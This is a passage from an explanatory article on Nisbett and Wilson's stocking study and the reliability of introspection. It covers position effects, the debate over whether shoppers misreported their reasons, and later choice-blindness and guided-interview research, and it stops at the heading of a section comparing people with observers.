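# Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study and the unreliability of introspective self-report

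## What did Nisbett and Wilson find, and what did they conclude?

The stocking study is a small field experiment from the 1970s on how well people can explain their own choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, showed passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. The passers-by favoured the pair on the far right. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned the stockings' position.

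Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described the stocking study in two paragraphs of *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 29-page review article. They used it as one piece of evidence for their broader claim that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, and that people explain what they did by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Philosophers still argue over the study, which many of them take as proof that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes that reading.

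Introspective access means direct awareness of one's own mental processes, rather than inference from outside evidence. A shopper with introspective access to her choice would know what produced it in a way that an observer could not. Confabulation means giving a sincere but ungrounded explanation of one's own choice or behaviour. Some confabulation is a symptom of brain disorder, but healthy people do it too. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, treats the stocking study as the paradigm example, in which a person asked for a reason gives an answer that expresses an "ill-grounded" belief. As Bortolotti (2018) points out in *Stranger than fiction*, people who confabulate are unaware of the information that would make their explanations accurate, so they usually aren't in a position to admit ignorance.

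This possibility was awkward for social scientists in 1977, because so much of their work consisted of asking people for reasons. Researchers had asked people why they preferred a candidate or a detergent, and why they had divorced, moved house, gone to graduate school or failed to use contraception. Social psychologists routinely asked their experimental subjects for reasons too. A few proposed giving up experiments, which often involved deception, and instead asking people how their minds would work in a given situation.

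Some cognitive psychologists had already doubted that people could answer such questions accurately. George Miller, Ulric Neisser and George Mandler had each written that people are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the process. Miller gave the example of remembering your mother's maiden name, which you can do at once without being able to say how, except that it came to you. But the research behind these claims dealt with perception and memory, and Nisbett and Wilson thought it was a substantial leap to apply it to judgment and choice. The claims also didn't explain why people who are stumped when asked how they remembered something answer fluently when asked why they like somebody. Nor did they allow for people ever being right about their own thought processes.

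Older experiments supplied part of the missing evidence. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they had typically tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the swinging cord, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be useless as a hint. Those who saw this decoy before the real hint all said that the decoy had helped them and that the real hint had not.

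### The survey in the shops

Maier's puzzle was a single spatial problem, and many of the other experiments in the review relied on deceiving people. So Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small studies on ordinary judgments, in which people plainly knew both what they had seen and how they had responded. Two of these took place in commercial premises and were presented as a consumer survey. In one, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of stockings. The interviewer asked which article was the best quality, then why the person had chosen it, and then directly asked whether the article's position could have affected the choice.

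Nisbett and Wilson report a pronounced position effect in both studies, meaning that shoppers tended to choose an item because of where it stood in a row. They chose the rightmost article far more often than chance would predict, and they preferred the rightmost pair of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position unprompted. When the interviewer raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice, usually with a worried look, as if they had misheard or were talking to a madman.

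Retellings tend to blur which goods were identical. Jeremy Dean, in the PsyBlog article *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, writes that shoppers chose among identical nightgowns as well as identical stockings, but only the stockings were identical. A shopper who praises the fabric of the nightgown she picked from four different ones may be right about why she chose it, but if she praises the knit of one of four identical pairs of stockings, she cannot be responding to a real difference in knit.

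Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident. They had tried to influence choices by changing the smell of the garments, but this failed.

Their 1977 account also omits a tally of the reasons shoppers gave and the number of people who chose each pair. The phrase that later writers quote, about "knit, sheerness, and weave", comes from a passage several pages later, where they list the kinds of reason that would seem natural for liking stockings. Wilson and Nisbett (1978) published the breakdown of choices in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior*, and Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani quote it in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* as 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent, from left to right.

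The counts below are reconstructed from the percentages, which is possible because only one whole number of shoppers out of 52 rounds to each percentage.

| Position | Published share | Implied count | Count if all four were equally popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 12% | 6 | 13 |
| Centre left | 17% | 9 | 13 |
| Centre right | 31% | 16 | 13 |
| Far right | 40% | 21 | 13 |

A chi-square test measures how far such counts stray from an equal split. The statistic is the sum of the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Here that is (49 + 16 + 9 + 64) / 13, or about 10.6, which with 3 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .01. If position made no difference, counts at least this uneven would turn up in roughly one in seventy samples of 52 people. This is decent evidence of a position effect, though somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests,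 because nobody had predicted the pattern beforehand. The much larger nightgown sample showed a preference in the same direction, which strengthens the case. The effect was only a tendency, since 31 of the 52 shoppers chose a pair other than the rightmost.

Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers favoured the stockings on the right because of a habit of shopping around, in which people hold off on the garments they see first in favour of those they see later. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point to an observation in the 1978 paper that fits this guess, which is that the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right. Critics have since used this observation to argue that people who compare items one after another may be right to deny that position influenced them. Attempts to replicate the position effect have had mixed results.

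The stocking study was one of several small studies behind Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion. In another, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were chosen to prime particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were expected to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight priming pairs made their target answers more frequent, raising the average from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had given each answer, they almost never mentioned a pair. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

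When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students were aware of the effect. For each target word, they compared the number of students who reported an influence with an estimate of the number who had been influenced. They made this estimate by subtracting the number of target answers given by students who had not seen the word pair from the number given by students who had. The number who reported an influence ranged from 0 percent of the estimate for some words to 244 percent for others, so students missed the influence entirely in some cases and greatly overreported it in others.

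People also reported influences that were not there. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a graphic passage about the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the readers found the scene. But 86 percent of those who read the passage said it had increased the scene's impact.

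### Causal theories

Any explanation of these results has to account for both kinds of mistake and for people's confidence when they make them. Nisbett and Wilson begin by distinguishing the contents of the mind from its processes. They accept that a person has access to the contents, which include much that no observer knows: her own history, what she is attending to, what she feels and intends, and how she rates the things in front of her. But they deny that she has access to the process by which a stimulus led to a response.

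Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people confuse mental processes with their results because the processes also produce intermediate results. An acquaintance of theirs was sure he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But that doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people cannot observe the process behind a response, they explain it by judging how plausible it is that this kind of stimulus would produce that kind of response. The judgment rests on a causal theory, a prior belief about what usually causes a kind of judgment or behaviour. People learn some of these theories from their culture, either as explicit rules (a driver stops because the light is changing) or as unspoken assumptions (a gift of flowers explains a good mood). They learn a few from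 their own experience, like the golfer who has noticed that he is grouchy whenever he fails to break 100. When none of these theories applies, they can generate one on the spot by looking for overlap in meaning between the supposed cause and the effect.

If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, then on Nisbett and Wilson's account he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties and chosen a sensible answer. He has not observed the guests causing his enjoyment. He uses his private knowledge only to check, at the end, that the guests weren't people he strongly disliked.

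An explanation built this way can easily be true. If a stranger hits someone and walks off, the victim will say that he dislikes the stranger and will give the right reason. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause comes readily to mind, is a plausible cause of the response, and has few plausible competitors. They expect errors when any of these conditions fails. Delay should make reports less accurate, because people forget what was present at the time and fill the gap with whatever their causal theories suggest. Their explanations should also become more stereotyped as a result.

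A stocking's position on a table seems a very implausible reason for preferring it. Nisbett and Wilson count position among what they call the mechanics of judgment, an idea they credit to the psychologist Amos Tversky. They also include the order in which things appear, the contrast with whatever came just before, and many cases of anchoring, the pull of a starting value on a later estimate. No one's theory of what makes stockings good includes their place on a table. A question about an object also draws attention to the object's own properties, and position is not one of them. Position also seems too trivial a cause, and Nisbett and Wilson thought people prefer causes that match their effects in size. They add that such effects could hardly survive if people knew about them, because a shopper who realised she was favouring items on the right would correct for it.

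Nisbett and Wilson admit that people don't feel they are guessing when they explain their own behavior. They suggest that people feel certain when they have a few salient and plausible causes in mind, whether or not those causes had any effect. Feedback rarely weakens this certainty. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress in his life, and if he sleeps well during a crisis, he can conclude that the crisis wore him out.

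### The job-applicant experiment

If people use shared causal theories to explain their own responses, a stranger who holds the same theories should explain those responses just as well. The stocking study could not test this prediction, but Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested it in an experiment described in the 1977 article.

They asked women to read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things about the file or the situation:

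- whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive;
- whether it described her academic record as superb;
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk;
- whether she had been in a serious car accident;
- whether the reader expected to meet her or some other applicant.

Each of these factors varied independently, so the researchers could measure each one's effect. After reading, the women rated how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was, and how flexibly she would deal with those problems. Then they reported how each factor had influenced each rating. A separate group, the observers, never saw a file. They answered only hypothetical questions, such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would influence how much they liked her.

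Nisbett and Bellows compared the readers' reports, the observers' guesses and the true effects. A factor's true effect was the average rating from readers whose version included it minus the average from readers whose version did not. A correlation of 1 between two of these sets would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly across the factors, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

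| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The readers were almost perfectly accurate about what had affected their judgments of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson had expected this, because the culture has fairly clear rules about what should count as a sign of intelligence. But the observers, who had read nothing, did as well, and their guesses correlated at .98 with the true effects. The readers' accuracy fell sharply on the other three judgments, and Nisbett and Wilson report that the observers' accuracy was much the same. The two groups gave similar answers whether they were right or wrong. The simplest explanation is that both used the same causal theories.

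Each correlation compares group averages across five factors, so it rests on only five data points. With so few, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true correlation almost anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive, so the data don't establish "no accuracy". Nisbett and Bellows had also picked several of the combinations of factor and judgment because earlier research had found effects that nobody would expect. The close match between readers and observers is harder to attribute to chance, since it appears in all four judgments.

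Nisbett and Wilson used this experiment to argue for a new, stricter standard for awareness. They argued that a report should count as evidence that a person is aware of a cause only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the stimulus and the response. Psychologists had generally accepted a correct report as evidence without this comparison, which is called the observer control. By the new standard, even the .94 for intelligence does not show introspective access, because people with nothing to introspect about scored .98.

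Nisbett and Wilson applied the same reasoning to the main body of research in which people had shown some insight. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, with at least some accuracy, how heavily they weigh different indicators in a diagnosis or a valuation. But their training taught them which indicators to weigh, so they could state the weights before seeing any cases. Nisbett and Wilson wanted researchers to ask what a stockbroker's account of his own decisions adds to his account of how the average stockbroker decides. They suspected it might add little or nothing.

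The standard is sensible, but a tie with the observers shows only that a report could have come from public knowledge, not that the person had no other source. Nisbett and Wilson argue here that if observers do as well, nobody needs to assume privileged knowledge to explain the result. Later researchers have criticised the comparison on other grounds, and some have found that people outdo their observers. Nisbett and Wilson report no observer group for the stocking study itself.

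### Limits they conceded

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. But they predicted the effects poorly themselves. Most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, and they were also wrong about many of the stimuli they expected to have none. This somewhat weakens the charge that they picked situations to favor their conclusion. It also fits their theory fairly well, since they too were relying on causal theories. The studies still can't show how often people misjudge their reasons in ordinary life.

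They also acknowledged that some people may have known more than they said. A shopper might deny that position influenced her because admitting it would make her look foolish. In the studies where the stimulus had no effect, such as the Updike passage study, people may have sensed what the experimenter hoped to hear.

The stimuli in these studies may also have often been necessary for a response without being sufficient, in which case people were right to say that something else mattered more. The reconstructed stocking counts give a rough idea of the size of the influence. Taken at face value, they differ from an equal split by the choices of 11 of the 52 shoppers. The others could have chosen the same pair wherever it lay, for reasons of their own, though not because of any real difference in quality.

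Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate about their mental processes. Testing that would require interrupting a process as it happened, telling people to attend to it, and coaching them in how to introspect, none of which they had done. They claimed that whatever introspective access people have is not enough to produce accurate reports about the role of a stimulus when they are asked seconds or minutes after responding. Elsewhere in the article they go further and say that even correct reports do not come from direct introspection. The main support for that stronger claim is the observer comparisons. The stocking study had no observers, so it does not add to that support.

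## Does the position effect replicate, and were the shoppers wrong about their reasons?

Some critics of the stocking study doubt that people generally favour the rightmost of several identical items. Others accept that the shoppers did, but argue that their explanations weren't wrong in the way Nisbett and Wilson supposed. Repeating the experiment can show whether the preference exists, but it can't by itself show that the shoppers were wrong about their reasons.

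### Right, middle or neither

Later researchers have found a preference for the right under some conditions but not others. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) ran a series of experiments on choices among equally valued objects and found the preference in only one spatial arrangement. According to Nakajima and colleagues, Arie Kruglanski's group found it in 2005 with athletic socks, but only when passers-by were short of time.

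Other studies, which Nakajima and colleagues also review, found a preference for the middle. In 1995 Nicholas Christenfeld studied which items shoppers in southern California had taken from supermarket shelves. When a product filled three side-by-side rows, 52 percent of the items taken came from the middle row, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. With four rows, 71 percent came from the middle two, compared with 50 percent by chance. Christenfeld found the same preference in people's choice of toilet stalls at a public beach, and others have found it with highlighter pens, chairs and chewing gum. But two studies of shelf displays, one in real shops and one in a simulation, found no horizontal preference.

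Nakajima and colleagues repeated the supermarket study in Japan and got a different result. One of them visited three supermarkets and counted the gaps that shoppers had left in rows of identical packaged foods and seasonings. At a university cafeteria, they photographed bins of disposable chopsticks before the end of lunch on five days, and 13 students estimated from the photographs how many pairs remained. In both settings, people took more from the right.

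| Item | Number of positions | Percentage chosen from each, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Stockings (1970s study) | 4 | 12, 17, 31, 40 |
| Groceries | 2 | 46, 54 |
| Groceries | 3 | 30, 34, 36 |
| Groceries | 4 | 21, 23, 27, 29 |
| Chopsticks | 3 | 24, 31, 46 |

The grocery preference is statistically significant but slight. Among products in four rows, shoppers took 181 items from the far right and 127 from the far left, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1, far smaller than for the stockings. They showed no sign of Christenfeld's preference for the middle, since exactly half of the 616 items came from the two middle rows. The p-values, which range from .002 to .030, are probably a little too low, because the tests count every item as a separate decision and a shopper who took three packets may have made only one.

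Nakajima and colleagues have no simple explanation for the difference between Japan and California. They suggest that hurry might contribute, since the cafeteria's customers had a 50-minute lunch break and Japanese supermarket visits are shorter than American ones. But they mainly suspect that people reach for what is convenient for their dominant hand. In their earlier experiment, participants picked products from shelves that each held four identical items. They wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, supposedly for monitoring but actually to steer them towards using a particular hand. Right-hand users took 62 percent of their items from the far right, and left-hand users took 63 percent from the far left.

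Handedness may also affect judgments that involve no reaching. Scientific American's *Right-Handers Tend to Prefer the Right Side* describes research in which right-handers tended to prefer whichever of two products or job applicants was on the right, while left-handers tended to prefer the left. Stroke patients who had lost the use of their dominant hand showed the opposite preference. The researchers proposed that people unconsciously associate good things with their more dexterous side. If the shoppers did this, a pair's position directly affected how good it seemed, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson believed.

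Kuehberger and colleagues studied the position effect because it bears on how people predict what others will do. On one theory, people apply general beliefs about behaviour, and on another they imagine themselves in the other person's place. Failing to foresee the rightward preference would count against the imagination theory. In the experiments, people predicted it correctly when they had enough detail to imagine the situation. This is a slight problem for Nisbett and Wilson, who thought position was too implausible a cause to occur to anyone, though someone who imagines the row of stockings and feels drawn to the last pair can predict the choice without knowing its cause.

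Nobody appears to have published a preregistered repeat of the whole stocking procedure, with the hypothesis and analysis fixed in advance and people asked for their reasons as well as their choices. The Japanese field counts came from shelves and photographs, so they include no explanations. Position can clearly affect choices among identical things, but the direction of the effect depends on the layout, which hand people use and perhaps how hurried they are. The original result is believable for the shoppers in that study, but it's a poor guide to what people will choose elsewhere.

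### Comparing the stockings one at a time

The argument that the shoppers were right about their reasons dates to the year after the 1977 paper. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, accused Nisbett and Wilson of using inappropriate statistical tests, defining causality incorrectly and stating their thesis in a form that no evidence could refute. Newell and Shanks credit Smith and Miller with the point that position almost certainly did not trigger the shoppers' choices, and develop it in detail.

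Suppose that a shopper examines the four pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair to the previous one if it is no worse. The pairs are identical, so her preference moves to the second, then the third, then the fourth, and she chooses the one on the far right. She has compared quality at every step and never considered position. If she had started from the right, the same rule would have led her to the leftmost pair.

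If shoppers followed this rule strictly, they would all choose the fourth pair, on the far right, but only 40 percent did. A looser version fits better, in which a shopper compares each new pair with her favourite so far and, because the pairs are identical, is equally likely to prefer either. The fourth pair has to win only one comparison, so half of all shoppers would choose it. The third has to win two, so a quarter would choose it. The first and second each have to win three, so an eighth would choose each.

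For 52 shoppers, the coin-toss version predicts 6.5, 6.5, 13 and 26 choices from left to right. The reconstructed counts are 6, 9, 16 and 21. The chi-square statistic for the mismatch is about 2.7, and chance alone would produce a mismatch at least that large nearly half the time. So the shoppers may have had no bias towards later pairs. Comparing the pairs in sequence would have been enough to produce the position effect, provided that they judged the pairs afresh each time. If each shopper had instead formed one lasting impression of each pair, all four pairs would have been equally popular.

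A good fit doesn't show that the shoppers did this. With three options, the coin-toss version predicts 25, 25 and 50 percent, fairly close to the cafeteria's 24, 31 and 46 percent, but few diners can have been comparing the quality of disposable chopsticks.

Newell and Shanks base their objection on the difference between proximal and distal causes. A proximal cause is the information that triggers a choice when it is made. A distal cause is an earlier factor that affects the choice only through the proximal cause. Suppose your mother told you when you were a child that spinach was a good source of iron, so you now believe spinach is healthy and order it in a restaurant. Even if you have forgotten her advice, you are right to say you ordered spinach because it's healthy.

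On this account, the proximal cause of the shopper's choice was a comparison of quality. Position was at most a distal cause, because it affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to claim that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

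They also set out four criteria for measuring whether someone is aware of an influence:

- **Reliability:** factors that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter, shouldn't affect the measure.
- **Relevance:** the questions should concern only information that is relevant to the behaviour.
- **Immediacy:** the questions should come during the behaviour, if they don't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
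- **Sensitivity:** people should have the best possible conditions for retrieving what they know, such as the same cues that were present when they acted.

The stocking study does well on immediacy, because the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as a shopper announced her choice. Its reliability is more doubtful. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that the 1977 data could not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, cues that suggest to participants what the experimenter expects. But Newell and Shanks mainly object on grounds of relevance, because the interviewer asked about position and not about comparing the pairs in sequence. They argue that to show an unconscious influence, the researchers needed to show that shoppers denied making such a comparison.

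### What the shoppers could still have been wrong about

This is a strong objection to the question about position. A shopper could reasonably take it to mean "Did you pick this pair because it was on the right?" and truthfully answer no. But if she says her pair is better than the others, she is wrong, and Newell and Shanks accept that their rule may lead to this false belief. She also leaves out the order in which she looked, which, on the sequential account, gave the later pairs their advantage. She may have been comparing quality, but a difference in quality can't explain why the fourth pair beat the third.

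The apartment example hides this problem because real apartments differ. Someone who says she took Thursday's apartment because it gets more light may be right. If all four apartments were identical and she still praised Thursday's for its light, the light would not explain her choice, and she would have left out the order of the viewings, which would help to explain it.

Newell and Shanks's framework allows for this kind of ignorance. They list five points at which a decision might escape awareness, and one is how a person uses information she knows she has. A doctor may know which features of a mammogram she is relying on and still be mistaken about how she combines them. A shopper may know that she is comparing quality without knowing that she chooses the later pair when two seem equally good. The sequential account may therefore mean only that she is ignorant of her own rule rather than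 of the effect of position. That depends on whether she could have described the rule, which the interviewer never asked her to do.

The difference matters more when the decision is serious. Newell and Shanks apply the same reasoning to a study in which prison inmates with more Afrocentric features, such as darker skin, had received harsher sentences. They suggest that judges may associate such features with hostility and consciously take perceived hostility into account. They call this deeply unjust. A judge who cited only hostility might sincerely report the proximal cause, but someone reviewing the sentence would also need to know why the defendant had seemed hostile.

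In *Degraded conditions*, a commentary on the article by Newell and Shanks, the philosopher Louise Antony (2014) accepts that the shoppers may have followed the sequential rule but asks why they didn't report it. She answers that the experiment was "a virtual invitation to confabulation". The pairs were identical, so there was no good reason to prefer any of them, and whatever reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong. Antony compares this to testing colour vision in low light. Introspection could be highly reliable when people act for reasons, even if they resort to theorising when they have none.

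Antony defends the everyday practice of explaining actions by beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers have cited the stocking study as evidence that such explanations are often false and that a science of behaviour could do without them. She is right that a choice among identical stockings can't show how often people misreport genuine reasons. The interviewer also asked which pair was the best quality, which implied that one of them was. But the comparison with colour vision is only partly reassuring, because people in a dark room can usually tell that it is dark, whereas Nisbett and Wilson mention no shopper who realised that she had no basis for choosing.

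Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to the commentaries, doubt that the shoppers were confabulating. They argue that the rule was partly in the environment, since a row of objects lends itself to choosing from left to right, and that the shoppers reported the crucial part of the rule when they said they had compared the items' quality. The second argument is weak. The interviewer had asked about quality, so a shopper inventing a reason would probably have mentioned it too. Also, the strict rule leads to the right-hand pair because of how it treats ties, and a shopper who says her pair is better has not reported a tie.

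Elsewhere in the reply, Shanks and Newell weaken their case further by conceding to two other commentators, Ogilvie and Carruthers, that many tests of awareness may pick up knowledge that people constructed after deciding. Even when people report what they knew at the time of a decision, it is hard to establish that this knowledge caused the decision. For both reasons, a shopper who says she was comparing the quality of the stockings may be right, but her report is not much evidence that she was.

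Another commentator, Hogarth, gives a reason why people might deny a real influence. A couple at a romantic dinner may say the lighting had no effect on their behaviour, while an experimenter who has compared dim and bright restaurants knows that it matters. Shanks and Newell agree that the couple lack the evidence to know this, because they experienced only one level of lighting. Likewise, each shopper saw only one arrangement of stockings. That makes her denial understandable, but it also supports Nisbett and Wilson, because she wouldn't need to compare arrangements if she had direct access to the causes of her choice.

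The charge that the position question was irrelevant faces a further difficulty. Sher and Winkielman (2014) point out that what is relevant to a behaviour depends on what causes it, so a researcher with the wrong causal theory will ask the wrong questions. Nisbett and Wilson may have had the wrong theory, but so may their critics. The evidence for the sequential rule is that the shoppers looked from left to right and that the rule would produce roughly the observed pattern. If pairs on the right seemed better to right-handed shoppers, the interviewer's question about position was relevant. Sher and Winkielman also think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences in general, although they agree that researchers have an incentive to use weak tests of awareness, which make it easier to conclude that people were unaware.

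*Telling Just What We Know*, published in *Philosophy* in December 2025, defends the shoppers more radically. It argues that the right target for introspection is the process of deciding, not the causes of the decision. Sceptics who overlook this commit what it calls a fallacy of "equivocal targets". They commit another, of "equivocal mechanisms", when they treat reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, as introspection. On this view, a shopper might be well aware of comparing the pairs, hesitating and settling on one, even if she had no idea why she chose the last pair.

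The stocking study can't refute this defence, since the interviewer asked people why they had chosen a pair, not what choosing it had been like. But the defence covers only reports of experience, and the social scientists Nisbett and Wilson had in mind asked people for reasons because they wanted to know the causes.

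## What has later research found about how people explain their choices?

Later researchers found ways to detect when people gave reasons that could not have been their real ones, which was not possible in the stocking study. Others measured how people weigh options and found that many can describe their own weighting well.

Some striking false explanations come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient two pictures at once, so that his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but he said you need one to clean out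 the chicken shed. So a person can fluently explain an action without any access to its cause. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in people whose hemispheres share information.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 healthy participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to slide the other face across instead. The participant picked it up and explained why they had chosen it.

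Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. They detected at most 26 percent even when counting swaps they identified after the researchers had described the trick. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they did no better with dissimilar faces than with similar ones. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have spotted such a swap. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. People fail to notice that they have been handed an option they did not choose, and often give reasons for choosing it.

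Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Participants were no more likely after a swap to say they had no reason. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, one participant who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as a reason. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face. Many reasons, such as "a nice face", could have applied to either face. In about 5 percent of the explanations after a swap, participants questioned their own motives.

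In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought no research programme was then pursuing. They later tested it in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, where they asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010, *Magic at the marketplace*). Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, so the experimenter could turn it over and serve the other jam or tea. Shoppers then tried their "chosen" sample again and explained why they preferred it. The experimenter swapped either the jam or the tea for each shopper, but not both.

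| How shoppers detected the swap | Jam | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Objected on trying the sample again | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Claimed at the end to have noticed | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Said only that the sample tasted or smelled different | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| Total | 33.3% | 32.2% |

The total is generous because it includes people who thought the flavour had changed but did not realise they had the wrong product. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or teas smelling of mango and aniseed, shoppers detected fewer than half of the swaps by any of these measures. Promising them their chosen product as a gift did not improve detection, and for tea it lowered detection from 46 to 20 percent. Hall and colleagues did not analyse the reasons shoppers gave, so the evidence about false reasons comes mainly from the experiments with faces. Choice blindness also occurs in less trivial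 decisions. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville) found that 100 people choosing between pensions detected at most 37 percent of swaps.

The design avoids an objection to the stocking study, that the shoppers were truthfully reporting a comparison of quality. The experimenter knows which face each participant chose. If a participant chose a blonde, dark hair cannot have been the immediate cause of that choice, whatever order the participant looked at the faces in. But this argument only works for reasons that fit the wrong face and not the chosen one. Someone who says "she has a nice face" may be giving the real reason for the original choice.

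The explanations for swapped and genuine choices were so alike that Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm. But a true reason can be just as long and confident as an invented one. The swap also gives participants misleading evidence. A participant who trusts the experimenter and finds herself holding a picture of a dark-haired woman has some reason to conclude that she likes dark hair. The experiment cannot show whether she infers her reasons from the result every time she explains a choice, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, or only when her memory of the choice is weak.

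### Noticing without objecting

Some participants may also notice the swap and keep quiet. Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps. When the researchers later revealed the trick and showed all the pairs again, participants picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened more after swaps than after genuine choices, whether or not they objected.

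Of the ten participants who never objected, nine said they had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photographs they were shown. If they knew the photographs were wrong, their explanations were insincere and so were not confabulation.

This is a serious problem for any study that assumes people who said nothing noticed nothing, but it probably does not explain away the original result. When the Tübingen researchers used black-and-white faces with 23 other people, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. Even identifying a swap afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time, since they could work it out from which picture they prefer. Stronger evidence of noticing is that 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the changes before the researchers revealed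 them.

Other studies suggest that participants leave swaps unreported partly out of reticence and partly because they don't notice them. In the three experiments of *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. They may have felt freer to object, or they may have checked more carefully. But *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a Lund University thesis, describes choice blindness even in people who had little reason to keep quiet, because the experimenters had told them to look for swaps.

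### Guided interviews

Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that a full test of introspection would involve coaching people to do it. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried something close to this. They repeated the face experiment with 30 students, making three swaps for each. After two of the swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons as usual. After the other, he handed over the picture face down and interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

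The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment when the two faces appeared, picture them again, and describe what happened next. He never asked why she had made her choice. If she said she had started with the eyes, he asked how she had looked at them and whether she could see the rest of the face. When she drifted into generalities or justifications, he brought her back to that particular choice.

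Students detected 80 percent of the swaps after an interview (20 of 25) and 33 percent without one (16 of 48). Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes if someone guides them. But the trials also differed in when students saw the wrong face. In the ordinary trials, it was in front of them while they explained their choice, whereas in the interview trials they first spent a long time recalling the original faces. This difference alone might have protected their memory. The interviewer also knew about the swap, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the recordings for hints about the faces.

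The interviews produced detailed accounts of how students chose, averaging 2,900 words compared with 208 for the ordinary explanations. Some students described laying one face over the other in their minds like a tracing, and others imagined saying hello to each woman and judging how she would react. Petitmengin and colleagues infer that these accounts are reliable because the students remembered the faces, but a person can remember a face and still misdescribe why she chose it. Decision times partly support the accounts, since choices that students described as immediate had taken an average of 1.2 seconds and those they described as harder had taken 4.5.

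### Comparing people with observers

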